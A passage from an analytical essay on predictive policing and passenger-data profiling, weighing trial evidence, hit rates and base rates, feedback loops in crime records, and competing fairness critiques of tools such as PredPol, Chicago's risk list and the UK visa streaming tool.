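These theories describe the future differently partly because they draw on different examples. Massumi's account fits false alarms and the Iraq war, while Andrejevic's fits patrol software, whose forecasts can be checked. Passenger profiling is closer to prediction when it targets drug smuggling than when it targets terrorism.

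Most of these writers overstate how far pre-emptive analysis ignores causes. The European analysts who flagged tickets bought with stolen credit cards knew why the pattern existed. They could therefore foresee that the criterion would fail once traffickers found another way to pay, which they could not have done from the correlation alone.

The possible remedies depend partly on whether pre-emption targets a suspect, a profile or an area. A suspect can demand evidence and a hearing, but someone who has been profiled first has to discover that the profile exists. Where software sends patrols to an area, there may be no individual decision for a court to review, and residents have to complain to the police or the city council.

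## The case for risk targeting, and what trials and hit rates show

Officials who defend risk targeting start from the fact that no airport has enough officers to search every bag and no police force can keep a patrol on every street. An agency without targeting software still selects people, by chance, by habit or on an officer's impression. Defenders therefore want critics to compare the software with those methods, not with an ideal in which officers never stop anyone by mistake.

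### What defenders claim

The European Commission (2020) set out the official argument in its review of the EU's passenger name record (PNR) law, which member states had to apply from May 2018. Airlines send booking data 24 to 48 hours before departure but collect passport data only at check-in, so booking data gives police longer to prepare. In one case, officers used the advance notice to arrest a fugitive with a six-year sentence for drug offences as soon as the plane landed.

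As in 2011, Commission officials gave more weight to finding suspects who were not on any list. Police forces told them of warning signs such as a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. One passenger, who matched criteria that analysts had written after the arrest of other smugglers, was carrying four kilos of heroin. In another case, booking data showed three children travelling alone out of Europe, with no record of who would meet them. Officers at the destination found a convicted sex offender waiting for them.

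Commission officials also argue that targeting leaves most people alone. In 2019 the software picked out 0.59 per cent of passengers for a closer look, and staff referred 0.11 per cent of all passengers to the police or other authorities. Nobody opened the records of passengers the software did not pick out. These figures show that the system is selective, but choosing passengers at random could be just as selective. The Commission therefore needs evidence that the system selects the right passengers, and its officials concede that PNR's exact contribution to an investigation is hard to isolate.

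There is better evidence that a tested score can beat a hunch. Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff published a 2016 study of New York police stops for suspected possession of an illegal weapon. Using only what officers knew beforehand, they estimated that in over 40 per cent of these stops the chance of finding a weapon was below 1 per cent. Making only the 6 per cent of stops with the highest scores would have recovered most of the weapons and narrowed the racial gap in whom officers stopped. But the researchers had data only on people officers had chosen to stop, so the study is more useful for deciding which stops to drop than whom to stop instead.

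The argument for targeting patrols rests on the clustering of crime. The criminologist David Weisburd reported in 2015 that in the larger cities studied, between 4 and 6 per cent of street segments accounted for half of the crime. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that funds research on youth violence, considers it well established that crime also clusters by time of day. In *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, Jillian Snider calls predictive policing a natural extension of hot spots policing, in which forces send extra patrols to the places with most crime. Hot spots policing has some of the strongest evidence in criminology, but Snider finds the record of forecasting software more mixed.

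Much of the dispute about patrol software concerns that difference. A police force can find its highest-crime streets with an ordinary map of last year's crimes, so software is worth buying only if it finds better places to patrol than the map does. Evidence that patrols on those streets work does not show that the software can do this.

In August 2025 the UK government announced, in *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, a real-time crime map of England and Wales that it wants in operation by 2030. It committed an initial £4 million and asked for prototypes by April 2026. The designers are to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders, so the map will draw on information about people even though it marks places. According to *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* from UKRI, the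 public body that funds the work, the map is needed partly because the UK has no single view of crime.

The project has since entered a second phase. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), the map will show knife crime, theft and other offences street by street, and pilots will aim to cut targeted local crime by 30 per cent, starting with knife crime. Fraser Sampson, in *Crime mapping in the AI era*, asks why police and citizens would not both want such tools. He was the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner and is now a non-executive director of Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to shops.

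### Trials of patrol software

PredPol's figure of 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 per cent, comes from the most favourable trial. George Mohler and colleagues published it in 2015, with results from three police divisions in Los Angeles and two in Kent, England. In Los Angeles they chose at random each day whether officers would receive a map made by the software or by the force's own analysts. Each map marked squares about 150 metres across for officers to visit when they had time.

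The software forecast crime better than the analysts did. Its squares in Los Angeles contained 4.7 per cent of the crimes, compared with 2.1 per cent for the analysts' squares, and across the two forces its squares captured between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' squares did. The trial is good evidence because it compared the software with trained people doing the same job. Two of the researchers, Mohler and Jeff Brantingham, had founded PredPol, but the random choice of map left them little room to favour it.

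The estimate of crimes prevented is weaker. The trial randomised which map officers received but not how long they spent in the squares, and the researchers calculated the 7.4 per cent from the relation between patrol time and crime. Officers probably have more spare time on quiet days, which would make patrols look effective even if they did nothing. The same bias should have affected days when officers used the analysts' maps, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect on those days, which counts in the software's favour. It doesn't prove that the software's patrols did better, since the analysts' patrols may also have had a real effect, of about two fewer crimes a week.

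A 2014 evaluation by RAND, an American research institute, was less encouraging. Its researchers worked with the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, who tested their own statistical model for seven months in 2012. The researchers randomly assigned three districts to receive forecasts of where property crime was likely, in squares about 120 metres across, and three similar districts to use conventional maps of recent crime. They found no evidence that crime fell further in the districts that received forecasts.

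They gave several possible reasons: six districts were too few to reveal a modest effect, the model may have added little to what commanders already knew, and the monthly meetings where commanders were meant to agree on a response did not take place. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a force consistently acted on good forecasts, but more about what a force may do with them in practice.

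Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues tried to separate the forecast from the response in Philadelphia, in an experiment published in 2021. They used HunchLab, the system that takes account of wind and phases of the moon, and assigned 20 police districts at random to four conditions:

- officers heard about the forecast squares at the start of their shift;
- a marked car patrolled the squares;
- an unmarked car patrolled them;
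- officers worked as usual.

The researchers targeted property crime for three months and then violent crime for three. In the property phase, they estimated that marked cars cut crime in the squares by 31 per cent, but the result was not statistically significant. Because the squares were small, the fall came to only a few crimes per district. Neither unmarked cars nor telling officers about the forecasts had a measurable effect, and nothing reduced violent crime. If the 31 per cent fall was real, the visible police cars probably caused it. The experiment cannot show how much the software contributed, because no marked cars went to squares that an analyst had chosen.

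### Predictions that nobody followed

In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, an American news organisation, checked PredPol's forecasts without running a trial. They compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a hit rate below 0.5 per cent. For burglary alone, the rate was about 0.1 per cent.

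The journalists examined predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, so defenders of the software cannot argue that patrols had scared the burglars away. A police captain told the journalists that the department had hardly used the system.

The figure is still hard to interpret, because a small square will almost always be free of crime during a single shift. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 670 squares of PredPol's size. Suppose that police recorded 400 relevant crimes over those 297 days, and that each prediction covered one of three daily shifts. A square chosen at random would then contain a crime about 0.07 per cent of the time (400 ÷ (670 × 3 × 297) ≈ 0.0007). On these assumptions, predictions that were right 0.4 per cent of the time would be about six times better than chance, but officers would have to visit about 240 predicted squares for each one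 where a crime occurred during the shift.

The Los Angeles researchers measured the share of crimes that fell inside the predicted squares, which is the natural measure for a police force that will patrol somewhere anyway. The Markup instead measured the share of predictions that matched a reported crime, which matters more to residents who find officers on their street because the software predicted a burglary there.

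### What happened to the products

Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018. A senior officer said the software had a good record of predicting where crime would happen, but that it was harder to show that the force had used the information to reduce crime. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost, a year after the force's inspector general could not establish whether it worked. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, which makes gunshot detectors, took over some of its technology and staff. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab in 2018 and developed its own patrol-planning product from it.

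Police forces abandoned particular products but kept the idea behind them, which the British map revives on a national scale. Its pilots will combine the map with community schemes and other policing methods. If knife crime falls, researchers can credit the map only if they also try the same methods in places chosen without it. Members of Parliament may press the researchers on this, since the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which began on 25 November, will examine whether police technologies deliver their intended benefits.

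### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's list, which brought an officer to Robert McDaniel's door, is the main person-based system that researchers have evaluated. In 2013 the police gave commanders the names of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. Jessica Saunders and colleagues at RAND published their evaluation in 2016. People had not been put on the list at random, so the researchers matched those on it with others who had similar records. They also examined homicides across the city.

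People on the list were no more or less likely than their matches to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings, although the police had presented it as a way to help people avoid violence. Officers had also received little guidance on what to do with the names.

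The list did identify some people in danger. Of 405 people killed in the city in the year from March 2013, three were on it. That is 0.7 per cent of those listed, compared with about 0.015 per cent of Chicago's 2.7 million residents, so a person on the list was nearly 50 times more likely than an average resident to be killed. But more than 99 per cent of those listed were not killed that year, and even if the police had protected everyone on the list perfectly, they would have prevented fewer than 1 per cent of the killings.

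The police later extended the scores to almost 400,000 people. The department stopped using the system in November 2019, and two months later the city's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable and that the model had counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

### Matches in passenger data

No comparable trial exists for PNR, so the debate has relied on counts of matches. The Court of Justice of the European Union observed in June 2022 that at least five in six of the people flagged automatically in 2018 and 2019 were found on review to be wrong matches. The Court took this from the Commission's review, where the percentages work out to about 84 per cent for 2018 and 81 per cent for 2019, so the 2019 figure is slightly below five in six.

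*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, from the digital rights network EDRi, argues that this error rate alone should have shown that the method is unsuitable. The Court disagreed, partly because staff must check each match before anyone acts on it.

The figure covers only errors that staff caught at their desks, before an officer approached the traveller, which is narrower than either side's use of it suggests. It also combines the risk profiles that Amoore writes about with comparisons against lists of wanted people, and those comparisons go wrong for mundane reasons. According to *Passenger data at German police* (2021), German software confused people whose names had similar spellings, and bookings often lacked a date of birth that would have told them apart. In 2019 the software produced 111,588 matches, of which 1,960 survived review.

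The German government has since published fuller numbers in answers to opposition members of parliament. The Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) contains the figures for 2024, and its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) contains those for 2025.

| Germany | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers, counting frequent flyers each time | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
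| Cases from matches with police databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from matches with patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Times officers found the person sought | 10,426 | 12,819 |

Staff now discard about six in ten cases, a much smaller share than in the earlier German and European figures, though agencies may have counted differently. The people officers found in 2025 included 1,556 wanted for arrest, and federal police arrested 982 of them as they entered the country. Another 5,408 were listed for an open check and 2,549 for covert observation. Overall, officers found someone they were looking for in about 5 per cent of the initial cases. The true yield may be higher, because the government has not compiled results for the 76,204 referrals that concerned objects police were seeking.

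These are real results, but nearly all the matches came from police databases. Only patterns can reveal a suspect who is on no list. That was the Commission's main argument for PNR, but patterns produced fewer than 2 per cent of the German cases in 2025. The government's answer gives no outcomes for those cases. The government may know of successes, since the Commission's heroin smuggler was a pattern match, but there is no public data for calculating a hit rate for pattern matches.

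The patterns are replaced fairly often, as one would expect from Amoore's mobile norm. On 13 October 2025 Germany had 83 in use, of which 53 served the federal police, 27 customs and three the federal criminal police. Only 17 had run for more than a year, although one dated from December 2021. The Commission also wants analysts to keep revising their criteria, and says that they need records of the whole passenger population to distinguish normal from suspicious behaviour. Yet it found in its review that some police and customs services gave little feedback on the cases they received, the same weakness that John Vine found at Heathrow in 2012.

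### American claims

US officials detected more than 950 terrorism suspects at the northern and southern borders in September 2025, compared with several dozen a month earlier, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Rodney Scott, the head of Customs and Border Protection, told the newspaper that the rise was good news because it meant officers were detecting more suspects, not that more were coming.

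A simpler explanation for much of the rise is that the government widened the category of terrorism suspects. During 2025 it designated several cartels and gangs, including Tren de Aragua and MS-13, as terrorist organisations. Dailyfly's *More Than 6,500 Suspected Terrorists Blocked from Entering U.S. This Year* attributes the unprecedented number of apprehensions to the inclusion of their members. A government may have good reasons for such a change, but it raises the number of reported suspects even if targeting has not improved.

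In the 2015 fiscal year, US officers stationed abroad or working with foreign airports advised airlines not to board 11,589 of roughly 88 million travellers, or about one in 7,600. HSToday's *CBP needs to evaluate performance of programs to prevent high risk travelers* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked for performance measures and baselines. Without a baseline, the 11,589 refusals could come from a system that finds most dangerous travellers or from one that turns away thousands of harmless ones.

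### Why accurate tests produce mostly false alarms

In the example of 100 drug carriers among a million travellers, the hit rate was about 0.8 per cent. It falls further when the targets are rarer, even if the system misses almost none of them. Suppose that 10 million travellers include 100 real targets. The software flags 99 per cent of the targets and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

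- true flags: 99 per cent of 100 = 99
- false flags: 1 per cent of 9,999,900 = 99,999
- hit rate: 99 ÷ (99 + 99,999) = about 0.1 per cent

Roughly one flagged traveller in a thousand is a target. False flags outnumber true ones because the software checks so many innocent people, not because it is faulty. When the same software looks for something common, a much larger share of its flags are correct.

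| Real targets among 10 million travellers | True flags | False flags | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 | 50% |

To reach a hit rate of 10 per cent with only 100 targets, the software could wrongly flag at most about one innocent traveller in 11,000. The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is high. Germany's system produced cases for about 0.14 per cent of passengers in 2025, and a false-alarm rate at that level would reduce the false flags to about 14,000. Even if the stricter software still caught 99 targets, which is unlikely, the hit rate would be only 0.7 per cent.

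Defenders reasonably reply that a flag raises the chance that a traveller is a target from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000, which is a great improvement for an agency that has to search somebody. A second check can raise that chance further. If reviewers dismiss 99 per cent of the false flags and keep 95 per cent of the true ones, officers will meet about 1,000 innocent travellers and 94 targets, a hit rate of nearly 9 per cent.

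The answer depends on what the reviewers know, however. They can dismiss a false match with a wanted person by comparing dates of birth. A match with a pattern is usually correct, because the passenger did buy a late one-way ticket, but the reviewer has to judge whether that means anything. Staff who have only the booking have little to go on. The calculation also relies on a detection rate that nobody has measured for terrorists, because that would require testing the software on a large group of known attackers.

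The arithmetic does not measure how much a false alarm matters. If officers spent 15 minutes on each of the 100,098 flagged travellers in the original example, they would spend about 250 hours per target. That might be justified if the target is carrying a bomb. It is harder to justify if a flag stays on the travellers' records and leads to the same questions on every trip.

### Why trials work for burglary and not for bombs

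Rarity also limits what a trial can establish. Researchers comparing two equal areas, one with a programme and one without, need enough crimes for a real difference to stand out from chance. If the crimes are independent of one another, a common approximation for the number needed in the area without the programme is:

**crimes needed = 7.84 × (2 − r) ÷ r²**

Here r is the fall that the programme causes, as a fraction, and 7.84 is the value that gives researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall at the usual significance level.

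| Fall in crime | Crimes needed in the comparison area |
|---|---|
| 7.4 per cent, as estimated in Los Angeles | about 2,760 |
| 30 per cent, the aim of the UK pilots | about 150 |
| 50 per cent | about 47 |

Burglary and car theft meet these requirements easily. Each Los Angeles division had about 58 relevant crimes a week, so three divisions would record 2,760 in about four months. In Philadelphia, the squares contained so few crimes that a 31 per cent fall was not statistically significant. The British pilots may have the same problem, since few neighbourhoods have 150 knife crimes in a year, and researchers will have to pool results from many places.

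Terrorist attacks are too rare for a randomised trial to be practical. Suppose that a country would suffer one attack a year without a programme, and that the government introduced the programme at a random half of its airports. The other airports would have one attack every two years. Even if the programme prevented half of the attacks it faced, researchers would need about 94 years to record the 47 attacks required at the airports without it. By then both the attackers' methods and the software would have changed many times, and no government would leave half of its airports without a programme it believed in.

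Smuggling is rarer than burglary but more common than bombing, and border agencies could test their patterns on it much more than they do. To estimate the patterns' lift, they would also have to search some passengers at random. US customs has used such random checks, called COMPEX, to estimate how many offenders its officers miss. If one passenger in 10,000 carried drugs, 100,000 random searches would find about ten carriers, so even a rough estimate would take a great deal of work.

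For terrorism, agencies can test only parts of the process. For example, they can insert the bookings of past attackers into current data and see whether the software flags them. This would show whether analysts had learned from old attacks, but a system that passed every time could still miss an attacker who booked an ordinary return ticket.

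## Discrimination and feedback loops: whether better data would help

A single hit rate for all travellers can hide large differences between groups. Suppose officers find drugs on one in ten of the passengers they search. The rate could be one in five for white passengers and one in twenty for Black passengers, who would then go through many more pointless searches.

Critics who object on grounds of equality make two arguments, often in the same article. Reformers argue that police and border records reflect past discrimination, so forecasts drawn from them do too, and that analysts can measure and correct this bias. Structural critics argue that these systems sort people by race even when they work well. They would scrap a flawed system, because correcting it only makes the sorting harder to challenge.

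### How records and patrols feed each other

Police learn about some crimes from victims and discover others on patrol, so their records depend partly on where they patrol. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and officers discover one crime for every two patrol shifts in each. Past patrols favoured district A, so the records show 60 crimes there and 40 in district B. The force has 100 shifts a month and allocates them according to these records.

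If the force allocates shifts in proportion to recorded crimes, officers discover 30 crimes in 60 shifts in A and 20 crimes in 40 shifts in B. The records now show 90 crimes in A and 60 in B, the same ratio as before. If the force instead sends every shift to the district with more recorded crimes, much as software does when it marks only the highest-ranked squares, the gap widens.

| Months | Records in A and B, patrols in proportion | A's share | Records in A and B, all patrols to the top district | A's share |
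|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 90 and 60 | 60% | 110 and 40 | 73% |
| 3 | 150 and 100 | 60% | 210 and 40 | 84% |
| 12 | 420 and 280 | 60% | 660 and 40 | 94% |

B has as much crime as A throughout, but under the second rule no officers are there to record it. Under the first rule the original bias persists but doesn't grow. How bad the loop gets therefore depends on how the force uses the forecast as well as on the data.

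Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a general version of this. They model the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day the force draws a ball at random, patrols that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. When the districts have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. If A started with 60 balls and the other district with 40, A would usually end up with between 50 and 70 per cent of patrols, and no amount of further data would correct this.

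If the districts differ even slightly, say with a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime on each visit to one and 11 per cent in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 records, the urn would need over three trillion records before the second district had nine-tenths of them. Police software drops old records, though, which speeds up the process. When Ensign and colleagues gave each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in each round and used drug-crime figures from Oakland, California, patrols converged on one district within 1,000 simulated days.

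Crimes that victims report weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the police happen to be. If reports reflect the true crime rates, the model gives the less criminal district this share of patrols in the long run:

**share = (1 + k)/2 − √[((1 + k)/2)² − sk]**

Here s is the district's true share of crime, and k is a fraction. Its numerator is the sum of the two crime rates times the weight on reported crime, and its denominator is the difference between the rates times the weight on discovered crime. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent and equal weights, k is 3 and s is one-third. The formula then gives the district about 27 per cent of patrols, compared with a proportionate share of 33 per cent. This distortion is much smaller than with discovered crimes alone.

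Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data by discarding records from heavily patrolled places more often. In the example, the force would keep 40 per cent of A's 30 new records and 60 per cent of B's 20, leaving 12 from each. This is close to dividing the number of crimes discovered by the number of shifts worked, which gives half a crime per shift in both districts. When they tested the correction on PredPol's published algorithm, the predictions, which had varied wildly from run to run, settled around the true ratio.

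The correction adjusts only for where officers go, so differences in how they police each area can still distort the data. If officers in A search twice as many people per shift, they may discover twice as much crime, and the corrected data will then still make crime in A look twice as high. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported crimes do not follow the true crime rates.

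### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland figures came from an earlier simulation in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). To find out how far police records differ from actual crime, they estimated drug use by combining responses to a national health survey with a synthetic population matching Oakland's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

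Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the 2010 and 2011 police records. It would have sent police to target Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey indicated similar drug use. The algorithm had only reproduced the pattern of past arrests, without any feedback. In a second test, they assumed that officers would discover 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm's estimates then increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen. They conclude that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

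Comparing drug arrests with an area's residents has a weakness, because people do not always use or buy drugs where they live. Lum and Isaac's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that roughly 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, for which home addresses are a reasonable guide. It adds that the feedback result does not depend on the survey, because the loop would make even representative data unrepresentative.

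The choice of crime matters more. Hardly anyone reports drug possession, so almost all the records come from officers. Householders usually report burglaries, partly to claim on their insurance. Burglary forecasts should therefore be much less prone to this loop. However, victims who distrust the police may not call them, and their streets may then get too few patrols.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

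PredPol's founders have used this difference in their defence. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler reanalysed the Los Angeles trial, whose maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. They compared the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested on days when officers had the software's maps and days when they had maps made by analysts. They found no statistically significant difference, either across the police divisions or inside the marked squares.

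Officers made about twice as many arrests in the map squares chosen using the software as in those chosen by analysts. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the software finding places with more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions, and in the third they fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent.

This is better evidence of what officers do than a simulation would be, but it answers a narrower question than the one in the paper's title. The comparison was with analysts' maps, which may already have sent officers to the wrong places, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests in both conditions were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches. The Los Angeles police make about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only 1.6 per cent are arrests, so the study left out most of residents' contact with the police.

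The design could not have revealed a slow feedback loop either. The maps alternated by day in the same divisions, so a crime recorded on a software day entered the records that both the software and the analysts could use the next day. To find a loop, researchers would have to keep some districts on one method for months and compare how their records diverged. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a force forecasts arrests or discretionary offences instead.

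Gizmodo examined real forecasts on a larger scale, using a download of more than 7 million PredPol predictions. It analysed those for 38 cities and counties and reported that they fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. This shows who bears the extra patrols, but not whether the forecasts were wrong, since those neighbourhoods may also have had more burglaries.

### Two meanings of equal treatment

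To correct a bias, analysts first have to choose what should be equal between groups. For example, there might be two groups of 10,000 travellers, with 100 smugglers in the first and 50 in the second. The software catches 80 per cent of the smugglers in each group and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| Invented figures | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers | 100 | 50 |
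| Smugglers flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Innocent travellers flagged | 99 | about 100 |
| Hit rate | 45% | 29% |

The error rates are equal, so an innocent traveller is equally likely to be flagged in either group. But a flag on someone in the second group is more likely to be wrong. To equalise the hit rates while catching 80 per cent of smugglers, the agency would have to flag innocent people in the first group about twice as often as in the second. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2016 that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' underlying rates differ. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse, and collecting more data does not settle that question.

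More data could show whether two groups of passengers smuggle at different rates. If officers had searched one group twice as often, they might have recorded twice as many smugglers in it even if both groups smuggled at the same rate. An audit that treated those records as the truth would reproduce the bias it was meant to detect. Searching some passengers at random, as US customs has done, would avoid this problem.

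### The visa tool

The British visa tool is the reformers' clearest case. The Home Office had used it since at least 2015, according to *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Euronews, 2020). It rated applications red, amber or green, partly using a list of "suspect" nationalities whose applications were automatically rated red. Caseworkers spent longer on red applications and had to justify approving one to a more senior officer. *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020) reports that about 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones.

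A nationality could be added to the list because of a high number of "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstays. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 2 per cent of visitors from each overstay. Officials rate the first country red and refuse 500 of its applicants, and they refuse 50 from the second.

- First country: 500 refusals + 10 overstayers among 500 visitors = 510 adverse events
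- Second country: 50 refusals + 19 overstayers among 950 visitors = 69 adverse events

The first country looks about seven times as risky and so stays on the list, although its visitors behaved no differently. Better data would have helped here, because the two countries would have looked equally risky if the department had counted only overstayers per visitor.

The gap in success rates is weaker evidence, because a tool that correctly identified poor applications would also produce a gap. Foxglove, the legal non-profit that represented the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, argued that a red rating led caseworkers to give more weight to evidence against the applicant. It cited a 2017 report in which the chief inspector of borders called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool". The Home Office could have tested whether the ratings had this effect by giving a sample of similar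 applications different colours and comparing the decisions.

No court ruled on the council's case, although Amoore writes that the council "successfully argued" it and that the Home Office complied with the court. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the judicial review. PoliticsHome's *Home Office to end use of racist algorithm for UK visa decisions* reports that the Home Office denied the tool was discriminatory and that its lawyers said the redesign was not an admission. During the redesign, officials were to use "person-centric attributes" and ignore nationality.

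The department still uses traffic-light sorting elsewhere. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, describes a tool that gives marriages a red or green light to flag possible shams, another that prioritises immigration cases, and Cerberus, a border programme meant to identify unknown threats. Officials often cite national security when they refuse requests for information. Chiusi, quoted in Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, says the public cannot tell whether Cerberus uses written rules or machine learning, let alone whether it profiles by race. The flaw in the visa tool became public only because a lawsuit forced the department to explain how the tool worked.

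### Race as part of the method

Structural critics think that an audit, however good, examines the wrong thing. Simone Browne, a sociologist of surveillance, supplies much of the history behind this view in *Dark Matters* (2015). In eighteenth-century New York, a law required enslaved Black and Indigenous people to carry a lantern after dark unless a white person was with them. In 1783 British officers there listed some 3,000 Black passengers in a ledger, with physical descriptions, to establish who had the right to leave on British ships. These controls singled out Black people by design, not through a mistake in the data, and a more accurate ledger would have served that purpose better. Browne's term "digital epidermalization", which Amoore takes up, describes how biometric systems continue to impose race on bodies by turning them into code.

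In *This is Not Minority Report*, sociologist Joshua Scannell (2019) applies a similar argument to patrol software. Scannell objects to the slogan "garbage in, garbage out" because it invites the reply that cleaner data would make the software an improvement on a prejudiced officer. Scannell argues that analysts cannot subtract a racist history from police records, and writes that "policing makes race", meaning that police practice helps to create the groups it then treats as dangerous. The patrol software HunchLab added bars, takeaways, schools and the weather to its data, which might have corrected for bias in police reports. In Scannell's view, any such correction came from treating signs of poverty as signs of crime.

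Arlington, Texas, is an example of how this can happen without arrest data. Its police chief described using building and housing code violations to identify "fragile" neighbourhoods and send officers there. In 2016, Black drivers made up 34 per cent of the city's traffic stops, while Black households were 14 per cent of those with a vehicle. The figures suggest how a measure that does not include race could send police to the same people, but they do not establish that using code violations caused the gap, and households are a poor measure of who is on the road.

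Scannell goes too far in claiming that crime doesn't exist before policing and that such systems can produce only racial oppression. The first claim is somewhat persuasive for drug possession, because lawmakers decide what counts as an offence and officers decide whom to search. It is weak for burglary, because the victim has lost something whether or not an officer comes. If the second claim were true, the Los Angeles trial would be irrelevant whatever its results.

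Sharma and Nijjar (2023), in *Post-racial politics, pre-emption and in/security*, call counter-terrorism methods "post-racial" because the software may use no racial category and still renew racial oppression. They cite a study of more than 30,000 attacks in over 7,000 cities since 2002, in which the timing of attacks was close to random, so that one attack hardly changed the chance of another. They argue that if so little can be learned from past attacks, judgments about who is risky come from elsewhere, chiefly from ideas of extremism that treat Muslims as the likely source of future violence.

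Random timing does not rule out patterns in how attackers travel or buy materials. But Sharma and Nijjar identify the weakest point in the reformers' method. To measure error rates by group, an agency needs many known outcomes, and for terrorism it has almost none. Neither the agency nor an auditor can therefore measure how accurate its suspicions of Muslim travellers are.

Amoore argues that corrections like those made after the Sri Lankan police admitted their mistake about Amara Majeed do not remove racism from the neural network but "allow it to amplify". She draws on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who held that race has no fixed meaning and gets a new one whenever a society changes how it classifies people. Grouping people by attributes a model has learned may be one such change, and deleting a racial category would not undo it.

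For Majeed, a more accurate match would have prevented the death threats, so it is hard to see how correction would have made things worse for her. The argument is more plausible for agencies than for individuals. Suppose that engineers cut a system's wrong flags from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and this improvement leads the agency to extend the system from one million people to twenty million. The number of people wrongly flagged would rise from 10,000 to 40,000. Researchers can test this version of the claim by checking whether agencies expand systems after correcting them.

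### Forecasts by British police and the Ministry of Justice

The two critiques often appear together in campaigns. Amnesty International UK's report on predictive policing, *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, says that almost three-quarters of UK police forces use technology that tries to predict crime. Part of Amnesty's argument is the one reformers make, that data from practices such as stop and search carry past racial profiling into forecasts. But Amnesty calls for a ban, as the structural critics do, and 19,000 people have since supported that call. Someone could accept the argument about data without supporting a ban, and instead require forces to leave out stop-and-search data and rely on victims' reports.

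The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime. This is a good argument for maps based on victims' calls, but it doesn't support maps based on what officers found when they searched people. Forces could show which kind they use by publishing their input data. The government has meanwhile gone ahead with its national crime map, which is to draw on much more than victims' calls.

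The Ministry of Justice's study was first called the "homicide prediction project". Officials had renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment" by April 2025, when Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, published documents about it that it had obtained under freedom of information law. The documents covered data from Greater Manchester Police on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. They listed the age at which someone first appeared as a victim, including of domestic violence, and health markers such as self-harm and addiction, which officials expected to have "significant predictive power".

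Statewatch said the data included people with no convictions. The ministry denied this. It said the project was only research and used existing records of convicted offenders to understand the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence. It promised to publish a report.

Police records of homicide are unusually complete, so a reformer could check whether people with the same score later killed at similar rates in each ethnic group. That check would not answer Scannell's objection that these systems turn vulnerability into risk. Someone who called the police about a violent partner could receive a higher score for doing so, and the score might be statistically sound. The ministry would then be counting a person's injuries against them, as Rouvroy's insurer does.

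### If the error rates were equal

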